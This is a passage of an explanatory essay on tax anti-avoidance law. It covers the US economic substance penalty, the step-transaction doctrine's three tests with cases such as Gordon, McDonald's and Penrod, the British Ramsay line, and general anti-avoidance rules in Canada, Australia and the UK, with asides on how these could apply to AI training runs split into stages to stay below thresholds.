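In 2010, Congress added a penalty for transactions without economic substance, equal to 20% of the tax underpaid as a result. The rate rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts on the return. Unlike most penalties for inaccurate tax returns, this one applies even if the taxpayer acted reasonably and in good faith, for instance by following competent advice.

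In *Patel*, the underpayment for 2014 was $484,420, so the penalty was $96,884 at the 20% rate or $193,768 at the 40% rate. The court applied the higher rate for 2014 and 2015 because the returns did not explain where the money went, who was involved or how the premiums were calculated. A disclosure need not include every fact, but it must offer more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". Patel did not owe the economic substance penalty for 2013 because the IRS agent had not obtained a supervisor's approval in the way the law requires.

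Nobody publishes a count of how often the IRS asserts this penalty or how often it survives a challenge. Proskauer reports that the agency's annual statistics do not list it separately and that its use remains rare. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, likewise found that the IRS had hardly used the 2010 law.

The IRS had discouraged use of the economic substance doctrine. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the agency's division for large businesses issued guidance in July 2011 limiting when examiners could apply the penalty. Examiners also needed an executive's approval until the IRS dropped that requirement in 2022. The tax lawyers Hani and Tebbs say the agency then began to assert the doctrine in several high-profile disputes. *Liberty Global* may encourage the agency further. Tyler Martinez of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which had supported the company in court,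 told Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026) that he expected the IRS to be more aggressive.

The closest official figures cover all penalties for inaccurate returns by large businesses, whatever the reason. TIGTA's *Few Accuracy-Related Penalties Are Proposed in Large Business Examinations* (2019) found that examiners proposed such penalties, totaling $1.8 billion, on 519 of the 6,709 returns they closed in fiscal years 2015 to 2017. Taxpayers appealed 308 of these cases to the IRS's Office of Appeals, which settles disputes before they reach a court. By December 2018 the office had closed 195 of the appeals and upheld about $8.3 million (1.1%) of the $772.9 million in penalties that examiners had proposed in them.

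In 92 of the 153 cases where Appeals cancelled the penalty entirely, the taxpayer ended up owing no extra tax, so there was nothing to base a penalty on. Appeals, unlike examiners, is also allowed to settle a case because the government might lose in court. The 1.1% therefore doesn't mean that examiners were nearly always wrong, and it may not apply to the economic substance penalty, which allows fewer defences. But some examiners told TIGTA that these defeats discouraged them from proposing penalties at all.

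### Unpredictability and deterrence

Business groups object that companies cannot tell in advance which transactions a court will disregard. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* describes briefs in which several of them argue that the Tenth Circuit's approach lets the IRS challenge routine transactions that comply with the tax code. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* adds that many innocent decisions have some tax motive. Davis Polk, a law firm, complains that the ruling gives no meaningful guidance.

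The objection is strongest against the penalty. It is harsh to make people guess what a judge will think Congress intended and then fine them for an honest wrong guess. Even the Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* accepts that taxpayers generally may plan in reliance on the code's detailed rules. The distinctions can also be fine. In *Cottage Savings* (1991), a savings bank exchanged mortgages for others of about the same value to claim a tax loss. Its economic position hardly changed, but the Supreme Court allowed the deduction because the bank had actually suffered the loss.

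Defenders of the doctrine reply that uncertainty deters avoidance. If companies know exactly where the line is, they can pay advisers to bring them right up to it, whereas a company that is unsure has reason to keep its distance. A 2010 House of Representatives report supports part of this argument, saying that rules alone cannot cover every transaction someone might devise. But the report also undercuts the claim about uncertainty, because it says Congress wanted to make the doctrine clearer and more uniform so that it would deter better.

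The company in the earlier example shows how far the reply holds. If its deal succeeds, it gains $750,000. If the deal fails, it repays the tax saving and is left with its $300,000 loss. A 20% penalty adds $210,000 and a 40% penalty adds $420,000, for a total loss of $510,000 or $720,000. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, a company that cares only about the average result should go ahead unless its chance of losing the tax benefit is above:

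- 71% with no penalty
- 60% with a 20% penalty
- 51% with a 40% penalty

Doubt about the law can push a company past these figures only if the IRS is likely to find the deal. If the agency notices one such deal in four, the chance of losing the benefit cannot exceed 25%, even if the government wins every case it brings. A company that kept quiet and risked the 40% penalty would then gain about $380,000 on average. Disclosing the deal would halve the penalty but give the IRS the information it needs to challenge the deal. Uncertainty may still deter cautious companies, including some with lawful plans, but it does little to stop a company that doesn't expect an audit.

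## The step-transaction doctrine

In *Liberty Global*, Judge Murphy could rely on a statute that defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. American courts had been combining steps without such a statute since the 1930s. Under the step-transaction doctrine, they tax formally separate steps as a single transaction if the steps belong together in substance. The Tax Adviser quotes the Tax Court's description of a typical case, in which a taxpayer wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C on the way. If the stops serve only to change the tax, the court taxes the taxpayer as if they had gone directly from A to D.

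The doctrine is the closest tax precedent for split AI training, because the two sides usually agree that every step took place but disagree about how many transactions there were. Dates alone rarely decide that question. Grossberg (2018), in *Attacking Tax Shelters*, notes that business dealings often have no clear beginning or end. Courts have combined steps five years apart and refused to combine steps 30 minutes apart.

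### Three tests

The U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987) describes three tests that courts use to decide whether to combine steps.

The binding commitment test is the narrowest. A court combines the steps only if someone was already legally bound to take the later ones when the first one occurred. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Gordon et ux* (1968). In 1961 Pacific Telephone, a subsidiary of AT&T, moved its business in three western states into a new company, Northwest. Pacific Telephone let its shareholders buy about 57% of Northwest for $16 a share, well below the market price, and offered them the other 43% in 1963.

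A bargain of that kind normally counts as a taxable dividend. The Gordons, small shareholders, bought 256 shares worth about $26 each in 1961 and reported no income from the discount of roughly $2,560. They relied on an exemption for companies that hand over control of a subsidiary, which the tax code defined as 80% of its shares. To reach 80%, they needed the Court to add the 57% to the 43%.

The Court refused because Pacific had told shareholders only that it expected to offer the rest within about three years, and had promised no amount, date or price. Justice Harlan wrote that a first step must be "identifiable as such at the time it is made". People file tax returns every year, so the tax on a 1961 purchase could not stay open until Pacific decided what to do in 1963.

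Under the interdependence test, a court combines steps if the first would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series". Grossberg illustrates the test with *Security Industrial Insurance* (1983). In 1971 E. J. Ourso's holding company bought a rival insurer, Southern Life, with borrowed cash, then liquidated it and passed its policies and assets to Ourso's own insurance company. The group described this as a purchase of shares followed by a tax-free reorganization. But the holding company could not have repaid its bank without the later steps, so the purchase made no sense alone. The appeals court treated the series as a purchase of Southern's assets for cash.

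The end result test is the broadest. A court combines steps that were parts of a single plan, intended from the outset to reach a particular result. In the leading case, *King Enterprises* (1969), Minute Maid bought another company, Tenco, for cash, promissory notes and Minute Maid shares, and later merged Tenco into itself. Minute Maid had no duty to carry out the merger when it bought Tenco, but the court still combined the two steps, saying the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only people who were bound to take the later steps. According to the case's headnotes in Tax Notes, the decision does not conflict with *Gordon*.

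The binding commitment test is objective, since a judge can apply it by reading the contracts. The end result test depends on what the parties intended when they took the first step. The interdependence test falls between the two, because loan terms and contracts may show that one step was useless without the next, but a step is useless only in relation to some aim, so the judge may still have to work out what the parties wanted. For that reason, the U.S. Tax Court calls the interdependence test a variation of the end result test.

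None of the three tests requires a wish to avoid tax. The end result test requires an intention to take the later steps, for whatever reason. This makes it easier to satisfy than the standard for illegally structuring cash, which requires the government to prove that the customer meant to prevent a report.

The narrow binding commitment test protects few taxpayers. *Timing Is Everything* (Di Giandomenico and Alarie, 2022) says that a court will probably combine the steps if they meet any one of the three tests, so a taxpayer with no binding commitment can still lose under either of the others. *Rethinking the Role of the Judicial Step Transaction Principle* (Keinan, 2007) adds that courts rarely use the binding commitment test and that the other two seldom lead to different results.

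### The McDonald's mergers

Melvin Garb, Harold Stern and Lewis Imerman owned McDonald's restaurants in five states. By 1972 they had fallen out with the company, which wanted to buy all their restaurants. The owners asked for cash, but McDonald's insisted on paying in its own shares, because the accounting rules of the time would then let it simply add their companies' books to its own. They compromised: the group would take shares and could sell them in a public offering that McDonald's planned for June 1973.

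The merger took effect on 1 April 1973. McDonald's postponed the offering after a critical report by a brokerage house pushed down the share price. On 3 October the group sold all but 100 of its 361,235 shares for just over $71 each, more than $25 million in total.

A merger of this kind is tax-free only if the owners of the acquired company keep a real stake in the combined business, a requirement called continuity of interest. If the merger and the sale were one transaction, the group had in effect sold its restaurants for cash. McDonald's subsidiaries could then base their depreciation on the purchase price of about $29 million instead of the group's lower historic cost, and would owe $566,403 less tax for 1973. The taxpayers therefore wanted to combine the steps, and the IRS wanted to treat them separately.

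The binding commitment test favoured the IRS because the group could have kept its shares indefinitely. McDonald's did not care whether the group sold them, and had not bound itself to go ahead with the June offering.

The end result test favoured the taxpayers. The U.S. Tax Court found in *McDonald's of Zion, 432, Ill., Inc. v. Commissioner* (1981) that the three men had intended from the start to sell virtually all their shares.

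The result of the interdependence test depends on whose aims the judge considers. The merger was useful to McDonald's whether or not the group sold its shares, because McDonald's got the restaurants and got rid of three troublesome franchisees. The group, however, had already rejected a merger without a sale. The Tax Court ruled for the IRS because it considered the two steps independent, since the merger did not commit the group to sell.

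In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois, Inc. v. C.I.R.* (1982), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, reversed that ruling. It said the Tax Court had applied the binding commitment test under another name. It thought the right question was whether the merger would have happened if the group had been unable to sell its shares, and answered "certainly no". It also said the facts met the spirit of the binding commitment test, if not the letter, and that the test was unsuitable for a series of transactions lasting only six months.

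The Seventh Circuit had the better argument about interdependence, because a merger needs both sides' consent and the group would not have agreed to this one without the prospect of a sale. But its approach makes the test less objective, since a judge has to know what the group would have accepted.

The Treasury ended this dispute with regulations in 1998. A later sale of the shares to an unrelated buyer no longer disqualifies a merger from tax-free treatment. The Treasury replaced an inquiry into the seller's intention with a check on who bought the shares, much as the SEC replaced its five factors with a 30-day gap. Courts still apply the three tests to other kinds of transaction.

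### Evidence of a plan

Two years after the Garb-Stern merger, McDonald's made a very similar deal with the Penrods, who ran 16 of its restaurants in South Florida. On 15 May 1975, Jack Penrod, his two brothers and a brother-in-law exchanged their companies for 106,464 McDonald's shares. In January 1976 they sold 90% of the shares. This time the IRS wanted to combine the steps, so that the family would owe tax on the exchange immediately. The family had the burden of proving the IRS wrong, and they met it.

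The U.S. Tax Court concentrated on Jack, who had led the negotiations. It decided that he had not meant to sell when he acquired the shares. The evidence differed from the Garb-Stern evidence in several ways:

| Evidence | Garb-Stern group | Penrods |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they asked for | Cash | Never asked for cash |
| First chance to sell | Put all their shares into the planned June offering | Let the chance pass in August 1975 |
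| Share price | Stayed in the offering while the price fell from the $60s to about $52 | Asked to sell after the price rose from $44 to $58 |
| Documents | Their lawyer called it "imperative" to close in time for the June offering | A letter told a bank that Jack would keep about $2 million of shares as security |
| Events after the merger | Nothing that explains the decision to sell | Disputes with McDonald's, which dismissed one of the brothers |
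| Time from merger to sale | Six months | Eight months |

The time from merger to sale was almost the same in the two cases, so it cannot explain the different outcomes. Documents from before the first step are usually more informative, particularly if they were written without tax in mind. The bank letter was good evidence because the bank relied on Jack's shares as security for a loan, although he arranged the loan five months after the merger. The family's lawyers had also written, in their opinion that the merger was tax-free, that the shareholders had no present intention to sell. That statement is weaker evidence because the lawyers' conclusion depended on it.

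Some of the evidence suggested that Jack had intended to sell his shares. He had been planning a rival chain of restaurants, Wuv's, since 1974, and he set up the company the day after the merger. The IRS argued that he must have intended to pay for it by selling the shares. But Jack had calculated that he could open 30 restaurants with $1.5 million of his own funds, and then arranged a loan of $2 million. The judge accepted that he had expected to keep the shares and run Wuv's at the same time, though another judge might reasonably have decided otherwise.

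The plan linking the steps does not have to be in writing. In *Heintz* (1955), which the U.S. Tax Court discusses in *Penrod*, the owners of an arms manufacturer sold it for $5 million in cash and 60,000 preferred shares in the buyer. The buyer's representatives promised that the owners could sell those shares in a public offering about 30 days later. The 35-page contract did not mention this promise. Delays prevented the offering, and the owners instead sold the shares privately that August. The court still treated the private sale as part of the original deal.

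People may also reveal a plan by what they risk losing. In the Garb-Stern case, the IRS argued that the three men had joined each offering only to keep their options open. The U.S. Tax Court did not believe this, because joining and then withdrawing could have lost them their one right to demand an offering later. The court also treated a late change as evidence. A few days before the merger, McDonald's had restructured the deal in case it turned out to be taxable, which it had little reason to do unless it thought the group might sell.

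### How often courts combine steps

Nobody seems to have published a count of outcomes under each of the three tests. The closest work is by Di Giandomenico and Alarie, who used a statistical model trained on about 200 decisions. Courts combined the steps in 80% of the cases where the parties had considered the timing of every step before taking the first.

This supports the emphasis on early planning, but the article does not give the same figure for parties who had not planned the timing. A judge who already thinks the steps belong together may also be more likely to find that the parties planned them. The sample leaves out disputes that settled before a decision. Alarie runs Blue J, which sells the model, and the article is partly a demonstration of the model.

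*Corporate Shams*, a statistical study of the Supreme Court's corporate tax-abuse cases, covers several doctrines together. According to a summary by the University of Southern California's law school, the study found that the government was 21% less likely to win if a transaction involved a third party. This is plausible for step transactions, since a step is harder to dismiss as a formality when it involves an outsider with its own interests.

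### Real steps and imaginary ones

A court may ignore an unnecessary step or rearrange the steps that took place, but it may not "generate events which never took place" in order to charge more tax. Keinan traces that phrase through several decisions.

The Tax Court applied this limit in *Esmark* (1988). Mobil wanted to buy Vickers, Esmark's energy subsidiary, so it bought Esmark shares from the public and exchanged them with Esmark for the Vickers shares. The law at the time did not tax Esmark's gain on such an exchange. The IRS wanted to tax Esmark as if it had sold Vickers to Mobil for cash and used the cash to buy back its own shares from the public.

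In both versions, Mobil ends up owning Vickers and the public holds fewer Esmark shares. But Mobil never paid Esmark any cash, and the IRS's version was no shorter than what the companies had done. As California Tax Lawyer explains, the court found no more direct route than the one they took. The court let them choose the route with the least tax because each step had permanent economic effects.

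*Esmark* would not prevent a court from adding up payments that someone has split. A court that treats four payments of $3,000 as one payment of $12,000 is combining payments the person made, without inventing new ones.

The Sixth Circuit set a different limit in *Summa Holdings* (2017). The Benenson family, who controlled an exporting company, combined two tax breaks. The first let exporters pay commissions to a DISC, a special kind of company that owes no corporate income tax and need not do any real work. The second was the Roth account, a retirement account whose investments grow tax-free, though Congress limits yearly contributions. Two of the family's Roth accounts acquired a DISC through a holding company, the exporting company paid commissions to the DISC, and by 2008 each account held more than $3 million.

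The IRS treated the commissions as dividends to the exporting company's shareholders, followed by contributions to the accounts that far exceeded the limit. Judge Sutton, writing for the court, rejected this. Congress had designed the DISC as a form with little substance so that exporters would pay less tax, so the IRS could not object to its lack of substance. The family had avoided the contribution limit by using forms that Congress had authorised, and Sutton thought that any change to the law was up to Congress. Two other appeals courts reached the same result in related cases in 2018.

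Courts have not settled whether they may combine steps that each have a genuine business purpose, which Keinan calls the main controversy about the doctrine. The question matters for any project that proceeds in useful stages, because the developer can usually give a reason for each stage. The Seventh Circuit combined the McDonald's merger with the sale even though the merger had an obvious business purpose. A court that refused to combine steps with genuine business purposes would have treated the two separately.

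### The British cases

British judges began to combine steps when they reconsidered how far to follow the *Duke of Westminster* case. W. T. Ramsay Ltd, a farming company, had made a taxable gain on land and bought a ready-made scheme to create a loss of about the same size. It used borrowed money to make a series of loans and share purchases that produced a gain on one asset and a matching loss on another. Ramsay claimed that the scheme's gain was tax-free and its loss deductible. In 1981 the House of Lords looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss, because Ramsay had ended up where it began, apart from the fees.

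*Furniss v Dawson* (1984) went further, because its steps did not cancel each other out. The Dawson family wanted to sell their clothing companies to Wood Bastow. They first exchanged their shares for shares in a new Isle of Man company, which sold the clothing companies to Wood Bastow the same day and kept the money. The exchange would have postponed the tax on the family's gain, but the Lords taxed the Dawsons as if they had sold directly to Wood Bastow.

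Lord Brightman stated two conditions. The steps must form a "pre-ordained" series, even if nobody is contractually bound to complete it, and the series must include a step with no business purpose except avoiding tax. The second condition, which has no equivalent in the American end result test, protects a step with its own business purpose even if the parties planned the whole series in advance.

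In *Craven v White* (1988), the Lords made the first condition stricter. The owners of a family company exchanged their shares as the Dawsons had, but while still negotiating with possible buyers. A sale followed within weeks. By three votes to two, the Lords refused to combine the steps, because when the exchange took place the sale might still have fallen through. Lord Oliver required that, at the time of the earlier step, there be no practical likelihood that the later ones would not follow.

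In one of the appeals that the Lords decided alongside *Craven*, a company had split its land to stay below a tax threshold. Each company could make £50,000 a year from developing land before it owed a special tax. Bowater, which was negotiating to sell a site, divided the land among five sister companies so that each could use its own exemption. The buyer withdrew but later returned and bought the land from all five. Although Bowater had plainly divided the site to avoid tax, the Lords ruled unanimously in its favor because the eventual sale had been too uncertain at the time of the division.

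Under Lord Oliver's test, people can therefore protect a split by leaving the later steps in real doubt. That is easier for someone hoping to find a buyer than for someone who controls every step. British courts have since treated *Ramsay* as a way of interpreting each tax statute, and place less weight on Brightman's conditions as a separate rule.

### A plan formed halfway through

The three American tests all depend on what the parties had agreed or intended at the first step, which is a problem when someone makes a plan later. Suppose a tax applies when one person sells land to another for more than $1 million. A farmer sells a neighbour one field for $400,000 in January and a second for the same price in March, without planning to sell more. In April the neighbour asks for two more. The farmer, who has now heard of the tax, arranges to sell one in June and the other in September, at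 $400,000 each.

The four sales total $1.6 million, but the doctrine probably doesn't let a court combine them all. If the series starts in January, the farmer had no commitment or intention at that point to sell the other fields. If it starts in April, a court can combine the June and September sales, but they total only $800,000. The farmer therefore probably owes nothing, despite planning those two sales to avoid the tax.

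The result changes if more of the land is unsold when the plan is made. If three fields were still unsold in April, the planned sales would total $1.2 million and exceed the threshold by themselves.

The interdependence test could help the tax authorities if the fields depend on each other. If the only road to the first field crosses the fourth, the neighbour had little reason to buy the first unless they expected to get the fourth, and a court might conclude that the plan was older than the farmer admits. If each field is useful alone, the test doesn't help the authorities. MSSU's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a university's summary of a 2010 Tax Court decision, describes a family who sold land to a conservation body under three separate options. The buyer could exercise any option without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided. The IRS tried to combine the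 sales under the binding commitment and interdependence tests, but failed on both.

*Gordon* makes it hard to treat the January sale as part of a plan that did not exist until April. The rule is fair to the farmer, who could not have known in January that the sale would be the first of four. It also gives people a reason to delay making a plan, or at least writing it down.

In practice, the parties may disagree about which event was the first step. In *GSS Holdings*, an investment company linked to the Bank of Nova Scotia sold an asset to the bank in December 2011 and paid the bank $24 million towards its loss on the purchase. If the payment was part of the sale, the company's owner could not deduct a loss of $22.5 million. The trial court looked at the last two days of the dealings and treated the payment and the sale as one transaction. The owner said the series of steps had begun in 2006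 or 2007, when the parties made the underlying agreements and nobody knew there would be a loss.

Di Giandomenico and Alarie ran both versions through their model. For a December 2011 start, the model gave a 65% chance that a court would combine the steps, and for a 2006 or 2007 start, a 94% chance that a court would keep them separate. Parsons Behle's *Federal Court Clarifies Step Transaction Doctrine in GSS Holdings* reports that an appeals court later overturned the trial court's decision for misapplying the doctrine.

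A fixed aggregation rule would avoid the argument about when the series began. If the land tax applied to all sales between the same two people within 12 months, the farmer would owe it on $1.6 million, and nobody would need to establish what the farmer intended in January or April. The rule would also tax a farmer who sold four fields to the same buyer in a year without a plan.

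## General anti-avoidance rules

A rule that added up all land sales within 12 months would catch a farmer who sold one field at a time, but only because its drafters had anticipated that tactic. Many countries also have a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a statute that lets tax authorities cancel the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the wording of tax law but abuses it. A GAAR can cover a scheme that no drafter foresaw, but officials and judges then have to decide what counts as abuse.

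Most GAARs require an arrangement or series of steps, a tax benefit, a purpose of obtaining that benefit, and some kind of abuse. Suppose a country charges an extra tax on companies with profits above $1 million, and the owner of a company that earns $1.6 million divides it into two that earn $800,000 each. The division is the arrangement, and the benefit is not having to pay the extra tax. The purpose depends on the evidence, because the owner may have wanted to avoid the tax or to give two quarrelling children separate businesses.

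Whether the split is abusive depends on why the legislature set the threshold. If it wanted to spare small businesses, half of a larger business has a poor claim to the exemption. But if it wanted to discourage large companies, the owner did what it wanted by splitting the business.

The main rules combine these parts differently:

| Rule | Purpose required | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, section 245 | One of the main purposes (before 2024, the primary purpose) | Misuse of a provision, or abuse of the Act as a whole |
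| Australia, Part IVA | The sole or dominant purpose | None |
| United Kingdom, 2013 rule | The main purpose or one of the main purposes | Nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as reasonable |
| European Union, Article 6 | The main purpose or one of the main purposes | The benefit defeats the aim of the tax law, and the arrangement is not genuine |
| Tax treaties | One of the principal purposes | The benefit conflicts with the aim of the treaty |

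### Canada and the search for abuse

In *Stubart* (1984), a profitable Canadian company had transferred its business on paper to a sister company with unused losses. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to require a business purpose for the transfer. According to Cassidy (2018), Canada enacted its GAAR, section 245 of the Income Tax Act, in 1988 because of that refusal.

The rule's designers meant the purpose test to decide most cases. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) quotes David Dodge, a senior finance official at the time, who wrote that the rule relied basically on the test of non-tax purpose. Judges would consider the aim of the law only when someone argued that a tax-motivated transaction should escape the rule anyway. In practice, courts have made abuse the central question.

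They did so in *Canada Trustco* (2005), the Supreme Court's first GAAR case. A mortgage lender bought a fleet of trailers for about $120 million and leased them back to the seller through an intermediary. The seller used most of the money to prepay its rent, and the prepayments secured the lender's own bank loan, so the lender took very little risk. As legal owner, it deducted about $31 million in depreciation for 1997. Canadian rules restricted such deductions for most leased property but exempted long-haul trailers.

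The Court unanimously allowed the deduction. It reasoned that Parliament had based depreciation on what an owner legally pays for an asset, not on how much money the owner puts at risk, so the deal did not defeat the rule's purpose. Economic substance mattered only where the text made it relevant. The Court also put the burden on the government to explain the provisions' purpose, and gave taxpayers the benefit of any doubt. The law firm Fasken quotes the Court's requirement that "the abusive nature of the transaction is clear".

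The Government of Canada's 2022 consultation paper *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule* lists 24 cases in which courts overturned an assessment made under the rule. The government failed to establish abuse in 11 of them, an avoidance purpose in seven and a tax benefit in six.

### A series that can look backwards

Canadian law lets a company return the money its shareholders invested to them tax-free. In *Copthorne* (2011), a corporate group had recorded some of the same investment twice, once in a parent company and once in its subsidiary. Merging the two would have cancelled the amount recorded in the subsidiary, about $67 million. The group instead sold the subsidiary to a company higher up, which made it a sister of its former parent, then merged the sisters and kept both amounts. About a year later, the merged company paid about $142 million to its foreign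 owner and treated it all as a tax-free return of capital.

The group argued that the payment was not part of the series because nobody had planned it when the merger took place. But the Act extends a series to related transactions completed "in contemplation of" it. The Supreme Court read this phrase to include later transactions, so it was enough that the group made the payment because of the earlier steps or in relation to them. A remote connection would not have been enough. The Court found abuse and the group lost.

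The Canadian approach goes further than the American step-transaction tests, under which the outcome usually depends on what the parties intended at the first step. If the farmer had planned the January and March sales as a pair, a Canadian court might treat the June and September sales as part of the same series. If the farmer had made the January sale with no others in mind, the court would still have trouble linking later sales to it, because there would be no series for them to join.

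The broad definition suits staged AI training, since a developer normally trains a model further because of what the earlier stages produced. It would also cover developers who never thought about a threshold. A definition this broad is workable in Canada only because the government must also satisfy the purpose and abuse tests.

### Deans Knight and a line at half the votes

A general anti-avoidance rule can apply to someone who deliberately stays below a numerical threshold. Canadian companies may deduct old losses from later profits, but they lose much of this right if someone acquires control of them, which ordinarily means acquiring more than half of the votes. In the Supreme Court of Canada case *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), a struggling drug research business had about $90 million in unused losses and other credits.

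An investment firm, Matco, paid the company $3 million for debt that Matco could convert into 35% of the votes and 79% of the equity. The company moved its old business elsewhere and promised to do little without Matco's consent. Matco then found a fund manager, who used the empty company to raise $100 million from the public and invest it in corporate bonds. The company deducted its old losses from the new income. Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman's GAAR crackdown* (2023) reports that it claimed nearly $65 million in losses and credits for 2009 to 2012.

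The trial court found avoidance but no abuse. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to one. Justice Rowe, for the majority, said Parliament had restricted losses to stop unrelated buyers from using them against the profits of a different business. Matco's contract had given it the functional equivalent of control, so the deduction was denied even though Matco held only 35% of the votes.

Justice Côté, dissenting, replied that Parliament had used looser tests of control elsewhere in the Act and chose a majority of votes here because investors can count votes. This objection is serious because when a drafter picks a bright line for certainty, a court that looks past the line gives up some of what the line was meant to provide. The majority's answer is most convincing on extreme facts like these, where the company kept almost nothing except its losses.

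### The 2024 amendments

Before 2024, a transaction escaped Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) if its primary purpose was something other than saving tax. In *Loblaw* (2018), which the Government of Canada discusses, the trial judge found that a grocery group had misused an exemption for foreign banks, but thought the group's principal purpose was to make money from investments, so the GAAR could not have applied. In *Swirsky* (2013), saving tax was one of the main purposes of a sale of shares between spouses, but the primary one was to protect the family's assets from creditors.

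A taxpayer could also hide a tax-driven choice inside an ordinary transaction. Canadian Pacific borrowed in Australian dollars for the tax advantages of a weak currency. The court held that the loan's purpose was to raise capital and would not examine the choice of currency separately. If the company had first borrowed normally and then refinanced in Australian dollars, the result would have been the same, but the second step would have had an obvious tax purpose.

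Split AI training raises the same difficulty. The main purpose of a four-stage run is to train a model, and only the division into stages may be meant to avoid a threshold. To work, a purpose test must therefore apply to the division rather than to the run as a whole.

Parliament amended the general anti-avoidance rule in Canada's *Income Tax Act* in 2024. The rule now covers any transaction for which the tax benefit was one of the main purposes, which would reverse the result on the purpose test in *Swirsky*. The government had considered extending "transaction" to include a choice, but worried that nearly every transaction involves some choice that saves tax. The enacted definition still mentions only arrangements and events.

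Parliament also partly reversed *Canada Trustco*. A significant lack of economic substance is now an important sign of abuse. The listed indications that substance is lacking include money that travels in a circle, an expected tax benefit larger than the expected non-tax return, and a purpose that is almost entirely to save tax. A lack of substance does not settle the case, as it would under the American test. The consultation paper had pointed out that people put money into tax-favoured retirement accounts solely for the tax benefit, as Parliament intended.

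Finally, the amendments created a penalty of 25% of the extra tax. Before that, people who lost a GAAR case generally owed only the tax they would have paid anyway, plus interest and their advisers' fees. For the company in the earlier example that stood to gain $750,000 or lose $300,000, a 25% penalty would lower the break-even chance of defeat from 71% to 57%. People do not owe the penalty if they disclose the transaction under the Act's reporting rules, or if they reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical transaction.

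### Australia: purpose without mind-reading

Part IVA of Australia's income tax law, in force since 1981, has no separate test of abuse. The tax authority, the Commissioner of Taxation, needs a scheme, a tax benefit and a dominant purpose of obtaining it. A judge does not try to discover what the taxpayer was thinking, but draws a conclusion from eight listed matters:

- how the people involved carried out the scheme
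- its form compared with its substance
- its timing and length
- the tax result without Part IVA
- any change in the taxpayer's financial position
- any change in the position of people connected with the taxpayer
- any other consequences
- the nature of the connection between them

In *Spotless* (1996), a company deposited $40 million in the Cook Islands at a lower interest rate than it could have earned at home. The deposit earned more after tax only because Australia did not tax the interest. The High Court of Australia found that the company's dominant purpose was to obtain a tax benefit, even though choosing the higher after-tax return was a rational business decision.

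*Hart* (2004) is closer to splitting. The Harts borrowed $298,000, about $203,000 of it for a new home and $95,000 for their old one, which they planned to rent out. Interest was deductible only on the part for the rental property. Their lender divided the loan into two accounts and put every repayment towards the new home. Unpaid interest built up on the rental account, which increased their deductions. The High Court unanimously disallowed the deduction for the extra interest.

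The Harts needed a loan, and a judge who followed the Canadian Pacific reasoning might have considered only that need. The Australian judges instead considered the form of the loan. Its repayment arrangement made sense only because of its effect on the Harts' tax, and no one had to establish what they privately intended.

An objective test can still produce disagreement. In the High Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Taxation v PepsiCo Inc* (2025), the bottler Schweppes Australia bought drink concentrate from an Australian company in the PepsiCo group. Schweppes also used PepsiCo's trademarks, but the contracts did not mention a royalty. Royalties paid to the American parent would have been subject to withholding tax, while payments for concentrate were not.

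The Commissioner argued that part of the price was really a royalty, and that if it wasn't, PepsiCo owed diverted profits tax. That tax falls under a newer section of Part IVA, which applies to multinationals and requires only "a principal purpose" of avoiding tax. The High Court rejected both arguments in August 2025.

A tax benefit exists only in comparison with something else the taxpayer could reasonably have done. As the alternative, the Commissioner proposed a contract under which Schweppes paid partly for the trademarks. Pasialis and Wang (2025) explain in *High Court confirms no royalty withholding tax and no diverted profits tax* that the Commissioner's case failed because there was no reasonable alternative of that kind. The judges split four to three.

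The majority also differed from the lower courts about purpose. According to Allens' *High Court clarifies tax treatment of IP embedded royalties in PepsiCo case* (2025), the trial judge found a principal purpose of obtaining a tax benefit, and all three appeal judges agreed, provided there was a benefit. LSJ Online reports that the High Court's majority would have found no such purpose. The three dissenters would have upheld the diverted profits tax, which requires that purpose. Seven of the eleven judges who heard the case therefore saw a principal purpose of avoiding tax and four did not, on the same documents. When a statute lists the relevant matters, judges don't have to determine what a taxpayer was actually thinking, but they can still weigh the evidence differently.

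The Commissioner won *Spotless* and *Hart* but lost *PepsiCo* and an earlier leading case, *Peabody* (1994). He lost the two cases for similar reasons. In *Peabody*, he could not show that the taxpayer would probably have received the income without the scheme. Comparing a scheme with what would have happened otherwise would usually be easier for a split training run, since the obvious alternative to four stages is one run of the same total size.

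### The United Kingdom's reasonableness test

The UK's rule covers arrangements made since 17 July 2013. A court first decides whether it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes. HMRC must then show that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that no one could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action.

Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Suppose six of ten experienced tax advisers thought a scheme unreasonable, while the other four had respectable reasons for thinking it reasonable. A judge who agreed with the six should still rule for the taxpayer, because a reasonable person could hold the other view. The rule therefore applies only to schemes that hardly anyone would defend.

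Judges also consider whether the result fits the principles behind the legislation, whether the scheme exploits a shortcoming in it, and whether the steps are contrived or abnormal. The rule doesn't apply to VAT, so HMRC could not use it against someone like the launderette owner with twelve companies.

Before HMRC can cancel a tax advantage under the rule, an advisory panel must have given an opinion on the arrangement or an equivalent one. Three panel members consider each referral. ICAS's *Dirty dozen* points out that they judge whether the arrangement is a reasonable course of action, which is a simpler question than the courts answer. A court must take their opinion into account but isn't bound by it. HMRC can apply one opinion to everyone who used the same scheme.

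This explains why HMRC has issued far more notices than the panel has published opinions. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found only 19 published opinions by June 2022, but HMRC had already issued more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions to individual taxpayers. At least 80% of the published opinions concerned contrived ways of paying employees or directors. In April 2019 a minister told Parliament that every opinion until then had favoured HMRC.

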